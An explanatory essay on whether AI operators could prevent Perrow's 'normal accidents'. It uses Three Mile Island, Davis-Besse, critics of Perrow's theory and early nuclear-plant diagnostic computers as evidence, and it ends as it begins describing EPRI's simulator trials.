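# Could AI Operators Understand Failures Fast Enough to Prevent Normal Accidents?

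## What could the operators at Three Mile Island not understand?

A normal accident is one in which several failures, often small, interact in a way nobody anticipated. The American sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term after a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania overheated on 28 March 1979, destroying much of its core. He argued that some technologies will eventually produce such accidents however hard their owners try to prevent them, because operators cannot work out what is happening until it is too late to stop the damage. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he applied the idea to nuclear power, aircraft, chemical plants, weapon systems, shipping, banks and hospitals.

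Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. In *Normal Accidents*, the 1984 book that sets out the theory in full, he compares them to death, which is normal even though each of us dies only once.

His argument is about the limits of human understanding, and he made it when control rooms used dials and line printers. An AI operator is an AI system that monitors a plant or network, diagnoses faults, and either advises people or acts itself. It can read far more signals than a control-room crew, and read them faster, so it might catch failures before they combine. But it also adds software and connections to the plant, and these can fail too. To judge whether it would make accidents less likely or more likely, we need to know what the crew at Three Mile Island failed to understand.

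### Complexity and coupling

*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) lists four features of a normal accident. Its warning signals make sense only in retrospect. Several parts of the design and equipment fail. Operators make mistakes, though most are recognizable as mistakes only once the logic of the accident is understood. The failures together also do far more harm than they would have done separately. Perrow called this "negative synergy" and gave the example of two losses of two, which can add up to a loss of five thousand.

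Component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence, are much more common than normal accidents. When part of a dam gives way, the engineers may be unable to save it, but they know what is happening. Most of the famous industrial disasters are of this kind. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow includes the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. Even if there were a cure for normal accidents, it would not have prevented any of these four.

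People disagreed from the start about which kind of accident Three Mile Island was. Two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, argued that one valve had failed, that the plant had a planned way to cope with this, and that the operators had not followed the correct procedure. Perrow answered that many pieces of equipment had failed, that the design contained a major error, and that the company's own experts at the site had found the event baffling.

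The 1981 article does not yet separate the two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. Perrow writes of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled,'" as if the phrases meant the same thing. His book *Normal Accidents* treats complex versus linear interaction as one dimension of risk and tight versus loose coupling as another, so a system can have complex interactions but loose coupling, or linear interactions but tight coupling.

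Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. One of the book's examples is a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran along the floor to the seal around a shaft, leaked into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. This connection between the cargo and the engines was unplanned and existed only because the spaces were side by side. Other connections are deliberate. For example, a chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, and a fault in either stage can then upset both.

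Tight coupling means that there is little slack between parts, so people have little spare time, stock or capacity to absorb a disturbance. Processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and trouble spreads quickly. Perrow lists features of each property, given here in slightly plainer words.

| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|
| Equipment stands close together | Equipment stands apart |
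| One component serves several others, so its failure hits them all | Each connection serves a single purpose |
| Subsystems interlock | Subsystems stay separate |
| Few substitutes exist for parts and materials | Substitutes are easy to find |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls do several jobs and affect one another | Each control does one job |
| Operators infer the state of the process from indirect readings | Operators observe it directly |
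| People understand the process only in part | People understand it well |

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays do no harm |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods will do |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare | Some slack is possible |
| Backups exist only where designers put them | People can improvise backups |
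| Only planned substitutes will serve | Substitutes turn up by luck |

Systems occur in all four combinations of linear or complex interactions and loose or tight coupling. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, since a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on the far end and the line can stand idle during repairs. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts affect one another in unplanned ways, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which Perrow expects normal accidents. He cautions that systems differ only in degree, since even in the most complex plant nearly all interactions are linear, planned and visible.

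### The morning of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water then passed through the steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. The reactor circuit also included a tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam on top. In normal operation this was the only steam in the circuit, so operators, who had no gauge for the water level in the core, used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit contained.

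At 36 seconds past four in the morning, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop, probably because water had leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines of a purifying unit. Such a leak had happened at least twice before. Within two seconds the turbine shut down. With nothing to take its heat, the reactor water grew hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure until a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent as much as before, and the plant still had to remove it.

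Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running. But a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut, so no water reached the steam generators. A maintenance crew had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The steam generators had boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds. No one discovered the problem until eight minutes into the accident, when an operator, Craig Faust, opened the valves. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the operators a second problem while they were failing to solve the main one.

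The main thing the operators could not tell was that the relief valve was open. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had come down, but it stuck open, and reactor water poured out through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel went off, and the crew concluded that the valve had shut. The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Perrow adds that the light was a cheap remedy, fitted after the same valve had failed once before.

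Pressure in the reactor circuit then kept falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose, although the two normally moved together. At two minutes the low pressure set off the high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, which began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the circuit. The pressurizer level kept rising. Operators had learned in training never to let the system "go solid" (fill completely with water), because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may break. So about two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, Edward Frederick, the other operator at the panel, shut one down and throttled the second. The flow dropped to less than 100 gallons a minute, according to the President's Commission. Perrow's article puts the reduced flow at about half its former level, which is much too high.

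The rising water level in the pressurizer meant nearly the opposite of what the crew supposed. Because the pressure was so low, the water in the reactor circuit began to boil five and a half minutes into the accident. Steam bubbles took up room in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer. The more steam formed around the core, the fuller the pressurizer looked on the gauge the operators relied on. Seeing it full, they began to drain water off through another pipe.

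Other signs pointed to the open valve. The drain pipe below it was hot, and under one emergency procedure, 200°F (93°C) indicated an open valve. But the valve had leaked for weeks, and the pipe was often near that temperature anyway. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered a reading of about 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from when the valve had opened properly. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. At 4:20 instruments showed a higher neutron count than expected, another symptom of steam in the core. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found a high water level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen.

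The crew had ordinary explanations for some of the oddities and none for the others. Perrow reprints one supervisor's testimony that they knew they were facing something different but based each decision on something they already knew about. Perrow thinks people typically respond to contradictory instruments this way, building an explanation from what is familiar and discounting the readings that don't fit. Discounting readings was hardly foolish at Three Mile Island, since some of the instruments were faulty.

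The control room made the accident harder to understand. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and according to the President's Commission, the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that logged the alarms jammed and, by Perrow's account, was at one point an hour and a half behind. The Commission also noted that the panel showed the pressure and temperature of the reactor water but did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was boiling. An engineer could have quickly looked this up in a steam table if anyone had thought to ask.

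Shortly after five, the four main coolant pumps started to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and had switched them all off by 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core. At 6:22, perhaps at a newcomer's suggestion, they shut a second valve behind the relief valve, which stopped the leak, but they did not turn injection up again for nearly an hour. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core was above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. Perrow's 1981 article describes the core as damaged rather than melted, but his later *Accidents, Normal* reports that over half of it had melted.

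The operators knew that the pressure was low and the pressurizer was full. All they failed to understand was that the reactor's water was boiling away through a valve they believed was closed, which explained both readings. They missed this partly because there was no gauge in the core and no sensor on the valve, and partly because they explained away readings they did have. A computer in their place might have combined the readings within seconds, but it would have received the same misleading valve signal.

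### A race between diagnosis and damage

Perrow argues in words, but the argument has a simple arithmetical form. Operators can prevent an accident only if

*time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time to irreversible damage*

with the clock starting at the first failure. They run into the comprehension limit when they cannot finish the diagnosis before the failure has spread beyond recovery, however quickly they could act once they knew. Written this way, the book's two dimensions do different work. Interactive complexity makes the left side longer, because an unfamiliar connection takes time to find. Tight coupling makes the right side shorter. A designer can attack either one, and a plant with a slow process may forgive a good deal of confusion.

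The time operators have to understand a failure can vary widely between plants that do the same job. Perrow reports that the steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 minutes in one competing design and 30 in another. (He calls the competitors boiling water reactors, but those have no steam generators, so he presumably means pressurized water reactors from other makers.) The crew at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to find the closed feedwater valves, which was about six minutes too late. With a 15-minute margin, the same crew would have had seven minutes to spare. This particular lapse did little harm, since dry steam generators are not yet irreversible damage. The Babcock & Wilcox design appealed to utilities because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved expensive downtime. The company gave up that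 advantage after the accident.

The operators had much more time to deal with the relief valve. Alarms went off within seconds, but the first evidence of ruptured fuel rods dates from about six o'clock, some two hours after the pumps stopped. The crew closed off the leak at two hours and 22 minutes by shutting the second valve, a simple operation at the control panel. Nearly all of that time went to diagnosis, and two hours is a very long time for a computer. On this reading, Three Mile Island is encouraging for anyone who hopes that faster diagnosis could prevent normal accidents.

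The time the operators had to understand the accident was not fixed, and they shortened it by cutting back injection. The President's Commission concluded that with injection at full flow the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open. The wrong diagnosis therefore wasted time and also reduced the time available. One member of the Commission observed, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed, that the crew had to decide about the injection pumps before they could know which decision was wrong.

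Perrow also sees a problem in how the work is organized. Tight coupling requires fast, centralized decisions, which only someone with a view of the whole system can make. But complex interactions require people close to the equipment who are free to work out how one small failure has caused another. In *Accidents, Normal* he doubts that an organization can be both centralized and decentralized at once, and he finds no clear solution except massive redesign, which would bring inefficiency. An operator good enough for such a plant would need to take in the whole system at once, know every part in detail, and act quickly.

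An engineer had already made a similar point about a chemical plant. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* (pages 119–120), Perrow reprints part of the engineer's paper on a catastrophic failure during the start-up of a plant built around a reformer, a furnace-heated reactor that processes gas. The start-up procedure told operators to lower the fuel pressure and judge the effect by the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer. Over part of the range this did not work, because fuel in excess of the air supply passed unburned into the next section of the furnace and left the exit temperature unchanged. Here too a gauge had stopped measuring what its users thought it measured, and an operator who watched only that temperature could easily misjudge the pressure. The engineer expected people to remember the lesson for a while, then forget it as staff came and went. He concluded that if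 a system is so complex and so closely meshed that it takes "*superhuman operators*" (Perrow's italics) to keep it within safe limits, then the system needs some modification. When he presented the paper, an audience member objected that older plants were no better, and that he did not think anybody was sophisticated enough to run them safely.

Both men assumed that superhuman operators were unavailable, so the only remedy was to change the plant. Using an AI operator would be an attempt to supply a superhuman one.

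## Is the limit in the operator's mind or in the system?

A superhuman operator would help only if ordinary operators fail because of human limits. Perrow gave two explanations for their failures and did not distinguish between them. The cognitive explanation is that people settle on a familiar account of what is happening, misread whatever does not fit it, and run out of time. If that is right, a faster and better-informed mind could prevent some normal accidents. The structural explanation is that the parts of a complex plant can interact in more ways than anyone could foresee, so a better mind would understand an accident no better than the crew at Three Mile Island did.

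### Perrow's two explanations

Perrow's work mainly argues that the limit is in the structure of the system. He wrote in 1981 that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls," and that the danger grows with complexity, including the complexity that safety features add. His main reason was the number of ways that causes can combine. The nuclear industry trained operators on accidents that designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. It did not simulate accidents with several causes, because the possible combinations are nearly limitless. He expected the combinations to multiply as plants grew larger and more complex, until protection became "humanly impossible."

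In the same article, Perrow also makes the cognitive argument, describing how operators fit odd readings into familiar explanations. He borrows the organizational theorist Karl Weick's point that people see things when they believe them, just as they believe things when they see them. He also remarked that people choose a context before they make any deliberate decision. On this view, the crew at Three Mile Island went wrong when it assumed the reactor was full of water, before it decided anything about the pumps. Perrow later conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that his theory had touched on these cognitive limits but had developed them less than the structural side.

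Perrow's argument from combinations shows that nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance. His conclusion also requires that nobody can recognize one as it unfolds, from the readings it produces, and the argument does not show this. A doctor can diagnose a patient who has two illnesses that no textbook discusses together. Similarly, an AI operator would not need to foresee an accident if it could work out what was happening in time.

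*Accidents, Normal* describes two later scholars who strengthened the cognitive side. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, stressed bounded rationality (the limits on what people can know and work out before they decide) and the interests of groups inside the organizations. Those interests made training ineffective and often kept anyone from learning from accidents. An AI operator might ease the limits on reasoning, but it would do little about group interests that discourage learning.

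Scott Snook studied the 1994 shootdown of two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq by two American fighters. (Perrow's article wrongly places this in northern Iran in 1991.) The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots had called them by radio and flown past to look at them. Snook traced the shooting to many small mistakes and faulty mental models, combined with mismatches between organizations. He concluded that explaining it requires considering the individual, the group and the system together. If he is right, the two readings of Perrow each explain only part of the same accidents, and a better mind would remove only some of the causes.

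### The critics

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, doubted that normal accident theory was clear enough to test. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argued that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also thought that Sagan, by adding group interests and power to the theory, had replaced it with a different one.

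*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues, compares Perrow's theory with the record of whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners seldom crash. The paper adds that he classed manufacturing as low-risk although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but Perrow's chart puts chemical plants with nuclear plants. The paper is right, however, in its broader criticism that Perrow rated whole industries even though engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart.

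Perrow recognized part of this problem in a footnote, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, where he admits that he may have judged a system's complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related difficulty that no accident-free record, however long, can rule out a future normal accident at a plant.

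Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also found Perrow's theory too pessimistic. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they agree with him that backup equipment adds complexity and can cause accidents of its own. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But Leveson's group objects that Perrow considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that do not need to interact, or limit the harm from an accident whatever its cause. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

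Perrow's position is closer to theirs than it sounds. *Accidents, Normal* recommends either abandoning the most dangerous systems or redesigning them with simpler interactions and looser coupling, and it allows that nuclear plants may one day become highly reliable. The remaining dispute is mainly over how much efficiency owners would give up. A remedy like the one in the lifeboat example also works even if nobody understands the accident. Full injection would have done this at Three Mile Island if the crew had left it alone.

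Another criticism of Perrow's theory is its technological determinism, the idea that a machine's design settles whether it will have accidents. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, accepts that this idea is too narrow to explain something so social, but finds a second message in Perrow's book that he thinks may be more valuable. In *O acidente normal de Le Coze*, a review of Le Coze's later book reinterpreting Perrow, Rocha discusses how science deals with a complex reality only through models, which are very often partial, so people will always make errors. An AI reasoning about a plant would have to use such models too.

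These debates have not settled whether the limit is in the operator's mind or in the system. Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the core arguments between Perrow's followers and their main rivals have hardly changed over the years. The accident record offers a more direct test, because two people each found a stuck-open relief valve in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, one of them at Three Mile Island.

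### Two people who found the open valve

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same maker, began in almost the same way. On 24 September 1977, the plant lost feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back injection as the pressurizer filled. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, later wrote in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators either took part in the decision to cut injection or went along with it, and that nobody objected.

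After that, the two events went differently. Devanney's *A Little Background* gives the timing. About ten minutes in, Derivan realized that the water in the core was boiling and that the bubbles were pushing water into the pressurizer, although he had been taught that this could not happen. He did not yet know why it was happening. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building. Only a large steam leak could explain that, so he told the crew to shut the block valve, the second valve behind the relief valve, and the core was unharmed.

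At Three Mile Island the newcomer was Brian Mehler, a supervisor due to work on the plant's other reactor that day. An engineer phoned him at home, and he reached the control room at about 5:45 a.m., an hour and three quarters into the accident. Seven weeks later he explained his reasoning to investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979) records that he saw low pressure and a full pressurizer and concluded that steam had formed in the hot legs, the pipes that carry water from the reactor to the steam generators. He had never seen this happen, but he knew it had happened once on another shift.

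Mehler could think of two reasons why the pressure would not recover. Either the pressurizer's electric heaters were off or there was a leak. A colleague checked the heaters' circuit breakers and found them all closed, so the heaters had power. Mehler called up the drain pipe temperatures on the computer and saw that the pipe below the relief valve was about 26 degrees hotter than those below two neighbouring safety valves. He had the block valve shut, and the pressure began to rise. The crew told him that they had already looked at those temperatures and seen no difference.

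| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | about 9 percent | 97 percent |
| Did the operators cut back injection? | Yes | Yes |
| Time until the supervisor who found the leak inferred steam in the circuit | about 10 minutes | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Time until the crew shut the block valve | about 23 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | none | over half melted |

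Both cases favour the cognitive explanation. Neither man had an instrument that the others lacked, and neither had learned from training to expect these readings. Mehler's main advantage was probably that he had not spent the previous hour and three quarters assuming the valve was shut. He needed little more than half an hour by the official times, and about 15 minutes by his own recollection. *Accidents, Normal* itself credits "the insight of a fresh arrival" with saving the rest of the core. This is hard to reconcile with the structural explanation, which holds that ordinary operators cannot work out what is wrong.

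The comparison between the plants is imperfect because a reactor that has been running at 9 percent power makes much less decay heat than one at 97 percent, which gave the Davis-Besse crew more time. But Derivan did not need the extra time, since even the crew at Three Mile Island had far longer than 23 minutes. That crew also had similar clues. Mehler recalled that they had started extra cooling to lower the pressure in the containment building. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* adds that at about 38 minutes they switched off the pumps that had been draining the building's sump for nearly half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from.

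Neither man's insight was enough to put everything right. Derivan admits that even after his crew understood why the pressurizer was full, they were reluctant to turn injection back up because of the level on the gauge and their training. Mehler thought the relief valve was only "weeping" and did not realize how much water had been lost. He planned to go into the building and vent the steam by hand, but radiation alarms made that impossible, and he did not discuss raising injection with anyone. He had found the fault but did not understand the reactor's condition, and much of the core damage came later.

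### Warnings that did not reach the control room

Other people knew some of what the crew did not. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility considering buying a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, wrote a report on very small leaks. An NRC index lists a 48-page draft dated 30 September 1977, six days after the Davis-Besse accident. According to Perrow's summary, Michelson predicted that pressurizer readings would rise while pressure in the core fell, that operators afraid of a full pressurizer would cut back injection, and that this could damage the core within minutes. The NRC received the report in November 1977, replied that it understood the problem and told nobody else. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, that it had already considered these matters.

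The manufacturer also had a warning from its own staff. Kelly, an engineer it had sent to investigate Davis-Besse, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 proposing guidelines on when operators should stop injection. His superior, Dunn, followed up with a memo of his own. It reached the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch held it for months. When a colleague asked him about it by the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem," and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning to its customers only after Three Mile Island.

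All this seems to strongly support Hopkins (2001), who argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not, and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident. He adds that Perrow wanted to move blame away from the operators, and that his own explanation does this equally well.

Perrow had answered this kind of argument twenty years earlier. He called "failure in communication" the phlogiston of organizational problems, after the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain fire. Karrasch had told the President's Commission there was no such failure, only a matter of low priority, and Perrow agreed. Everyone at Babcock & Wilcox had done their job, and the priority looked wrong only in hindsight. The NRC received some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year from utilities and had no reasonable system for analyzing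 them. *Accidents, Normal* adds that investigators blame certain conditions they find before an accident, but nobody looks at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

This is a good defence of Karrasch, but it weakens the structural argument. If people missed the warning because they had too much to read, the limit was human attention. A present-day language model could easily read two thousand reports a year and, during the accident, search them for the odd combination of low pressure and a full pressurizer. Among the failures at Three Mile Island, this is the one where an operator that could read more would have the clearest advantage.

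It would still depend on what the reports contained. Derivan recalls that Davis-Besse's own report did not call the cut in injection an error, because its main author had been in the control room and believed it was correct. He also says Kelly's memo never explained that boiling had pushed the level up. Knowing the new rule was not always enough either. Perrow reports that the instructions issued after Three Mile Island proved dangerous at another plant several months later and were then changed back to something closer to the old ones. An operator still had to identify the kind of leak before knowing whether the rule applied.

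### Signals that people disbelieved

The crew also explained away evidence they had. At about 1:50 in the afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building. Mehler saw a straight spike to 32 or 33 pounds per square inch on the pressure recorder and first thought that someone had been interfering with the transmitter. The building's spray pumps had started automatically, as they should at 30 pounds, which fitted a real rise in pressure better than a single bad instrument. He and his colleagues switched the pumps off. According to Perrow, a Senate investigation found that at least one person had understood the spike at the time, but the news did not spread.

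A computer that considered the pumps and the recorder together might well have caught this. It would have had no earlier explanation to defend, unless its design led it to form one. But it could not have trusted every reading. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, temperature sensors at the top of the core went above their 700°F limit about 32 minutes into the accident, and the staff blamed failed instruments. The organization calls this a mistake, but the staff may have been right, because the main pumps were still pushing water through the core, and water at that pressure boils well below 700°F. A diagnostic system also has to decide which readings to distrust, but it can check each one against many others in the time a person takes to check one.

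### Measurements that were missing or misleading

The control room had no reading of the water level in the core or of the relief valve's true position, but the pressurizer gauge seems to have worked. EG&G Idaho, a contractor, examined the gauge's readings for the first 1,000 minutes and concluded that real conditions in the reactor could explain them. Experiments that imitated the accident produced a similar pattern. The pressurizer really was full, but people drew the wrong conclusion from that.

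Reasoning can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. Mehler had no direct view of the valve either, but he ruled out the heaters and compared three temperatures. After the accident, the NRC asked plants to tell operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone but to check it against pressure and other readings, which a program could do continuously.

It was harder to tell how much water remained, and Mehler got it badly wrong. A better reasoner could have estimated the loss from the injection flow and the water collecting in the building, but with a wide margin of error. If two conditions produce the same readings, no amount of intelligence can distinguish them without another sensor. But adding a sensor has drawbacks too. One Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the core because he thought it would make other problems worse. Perrow regards this as typical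 of such systems.

### Physics the designers got wrong

The structural explanation is strongest where nobody understood the physics. *Accidents, Normal* claims that the designers of Three Mile Island had not imagined that steam pockets could produce misleading readings, or that the fuel's zirconium cladding could react with water to produce hydrogen.

Perrow's 1981 article contradicts the first half of this claim, if it means that no one could have had the idea. Michelson had described the misleading readings, and they had occurred in a real reactor at Davis-Besse. Derivan's case contradicts the second half too. He had learned in training that a loss of coolant could generate some hydrogen, and his plant had equipment to monitor and control it, but the amount seemed incredible to him.

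The claim is more accurate about what the manufacturer believed. In Derivan's account, Babcock & Wilcox taught the right response to a leak from the water-filled part of the circuit, but neither it nor Westinghouse, another reactor maker, understood a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, where the relief valve was. His best evidence is a reply that Kelly's colleague Walters wrote nine days after Kelly's memo. Walters assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant, and he reported that the training department assumed so too. Events at Davis-Besse had already shown otherwise. So the warning reached someone who could have acted on it, but he rejected it because he had the physics wrong. Hopkins's explanation does not cover this well, since better communication would have delivered the same memo to Walters.

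The training also taught this mistake. Operators could fail their certification exam for letting injection fill the pressurizer, which helps explain why about a dozen of them at two plants made the same error. An AI operator built in 1978 from the manufacturer's manuals and simulator would probably have made the same error faster than they did.

Three Mile Island is a poor example of an accident that nobody could have understood, although Perrow built his theory on it. Every fact needed to find the open valve was either on the instruments or in someone's files. A machine could have brought those facts together in minutes, but to find the valve it would also have had to give Michelson's analysis and the live readings more weight than the manufacturer's account of the reactor. In an accident that no engineer had analyzed and that had never happened at another plant, a machine would have only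 basic physics and whatever the instruments could measure to work from.

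## What happened when nuclear plants gave operators diagnostic computers?

Engineers began building diagnostic computers well before Three Mile Island. Britain's Oldbury nuclear station, which opened in 1968, had a computer that traced alarms back through trees of possible causes, and two other British stations later installed similar systems. German researchers started on a more ambitious design in 1974. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American electricity companies, followed in 1976.

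The builders of these computers met in Munich in December 1979, eight months after the accident. GRS, the German reactor safety organisation that hosted them, published their papers as *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980). Most of the papers are hopeful, but the German team notes that the British systems had performed worse than expected, partly because their designers had overestimated how reliable the trees were.

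### Displays, filters, trees and rules

The NRC's own remedy was more modest. It required every American nuclear plant to install a safety parameter display, which gathers the most important readings on one screen so that the crew need not hunt for them along the panels. The display does not diagnose anything. At Three Mile Island it could have put the pressure and temperature of the reactor water side by side with the boiling point, a comparison that nobody in the room made. (The same round of reforms added about 100 new indicators to the control room, according to Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, so the crew also had more to look at.)

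Manufacturers soon offered more than the NRC had asked for. *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (Rouse, Kisner and colleagues, 1984) reviewed twelve such products. One of them, the Safety Assessment System, calculated how well the readings fitted each of four major accidents and displayed the scores as bars. If a crew had faced any other kind of accident, none of the bars would have represented it.

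Alarm filters are meant to keep operators from being flooded with alarms. When a pump stops, low flow and low pressure soon set off their own alarms, and a filter hides these so that the crew sees the first one. At the Loviisa plant in Finland, designers chose which alarms mattered by analyzing particular situations in advance. This reduced the flood but did not end it. If a second fault sets off an alarm that the designers attributed to the first, the filter may also hide the only sign of the second fault.

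Sillamaa and Acchione's *Disturbance Analysis in Nuclear Power Plants* defines disturbance analysis as any systematic procedure that helps an operator answer "What has failed?" The usual tool was the cause–consequence tree, a diagram that traces each possible fault through its successive effects. Engineers drew the trees in advance, and a computer compared them with the live readings.

In EPRI's version, which Meijer, Frogner and Long describe in the GRS volume, the computer checked 98 signals every second against their upper and lower limits. Whenever a signal crossed a limit, the program first looked for a match in a simple table of single events and common clusters. It had the trees for harder cases and a third level for engineering calculations. Each point in a tree had a required condition, such as "flow low," and often a minimum delay after the previous point. If an effect arrived before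 its supposed cause, the program discarded that branch. If only the delay remained, it showed the next message in yellow to tell the operator what might happen next.

The program also allowed for broken instruments. When one reading in a branch disagreed with an otherwise good match, the program could treat that reading as a "hole" and continue. It did not accept two holes in a row, and its designers recommended no more than one in a branch. That rule is sensible for a plant with one bad gauge, but at Three Mile Island several instruments were faulty or off scale.

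Rule-based expert systems arrived in the 1980s. Their designers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as "if–then" rules. A program could work forward from the readings to a conclusion, or start from a suspected fault and check whether the readings supported it. *REACTOR*, a 1982 paper from EG&G Idaho, describes a system for reactor accidents that both looked for a known event and determined which of the reactor's essential functions was in danger. The focus on essential functions eventually mattered more than the rules did.

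### From a rising water level to a named cause

The German system, called STAR, ran at the Grafenrheinfeld plant in Bavaria. Its trees covered five systems in the non-nuclear part of the plant and contained about 700 events. In the GRS volume, Büttner, Felkel and colleagues explain one small branch about a feed heater, a vessel that warms water on its way back to the steam generators.

Suppose the pump that drains the heater is off, and a tube inside the heater then breaks. Water collects in the heater. No instrument can detect the broken tube, so at first the computer reports nothing. Then the water level passes a first limit and sets off an alarm. The program finds this alarm in the tree, uses another signal to establish that the drain pump is off, and works back to the broken tube as the original cause. The operator can then act before anything else goes wrong.

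If nobody acts, the level passes a second limit, and the plant's control system tries to route the water around the heater. The computer doesn't receive the positions of the bypass valves, but the control room displays them, so the program prompts the operator to enter whether the bypass is in operation. If the operator types "yes," the program reports that the plant can keep running. If the operator types "no," it warns that the level will reach a third limit, which will shut down the main condensate pumps. The feedwater tank would then slowly empty and the feed pumps would stop, causing a loss of feedwater, which is also how the accident at Three Mile Island began.

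This is good reasoning from a single alarm, but it does not prove Büttner and colleagues' claim that the cause can only be the broken tube. The formal version of the same tree lists two possible causes, a broken tube or the loss of one spray degasifier, which removes gas from the water in the feedwater tank. The plant's instruments could not confirm either. Even narrowing the cause to these two depended on the engineers having thought of everything that could make the level rise, because the program would have given the same label to a cause they had left out.

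EPRI's system could identify a gauge as the source of the trouble, which the crew at Three Mile Island had found very hard. In one test, a sensor wrongly showed too much water in a steam generator. The automatic controller relied on this sensor and cut the feedwater supply, so the real level began to fall. The tree's inputs included a second level sensor, the difference between the two readings, and the mismatch between the water going in and the steam coming out. The program used these to determine that the first sensor had failed high. It predicted a low-level alarm and advised the operator to open the feedwater valve by hand.

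### What the trials found

EPRI tested its system on a full-scale training simulator, using nine faults introduced one at a time. The operators came from several electricity companies, varied in experience, and faced the faults during scheduled training. An instructor recorded when each operator noticed the fault and acted, with and without the computer's help.

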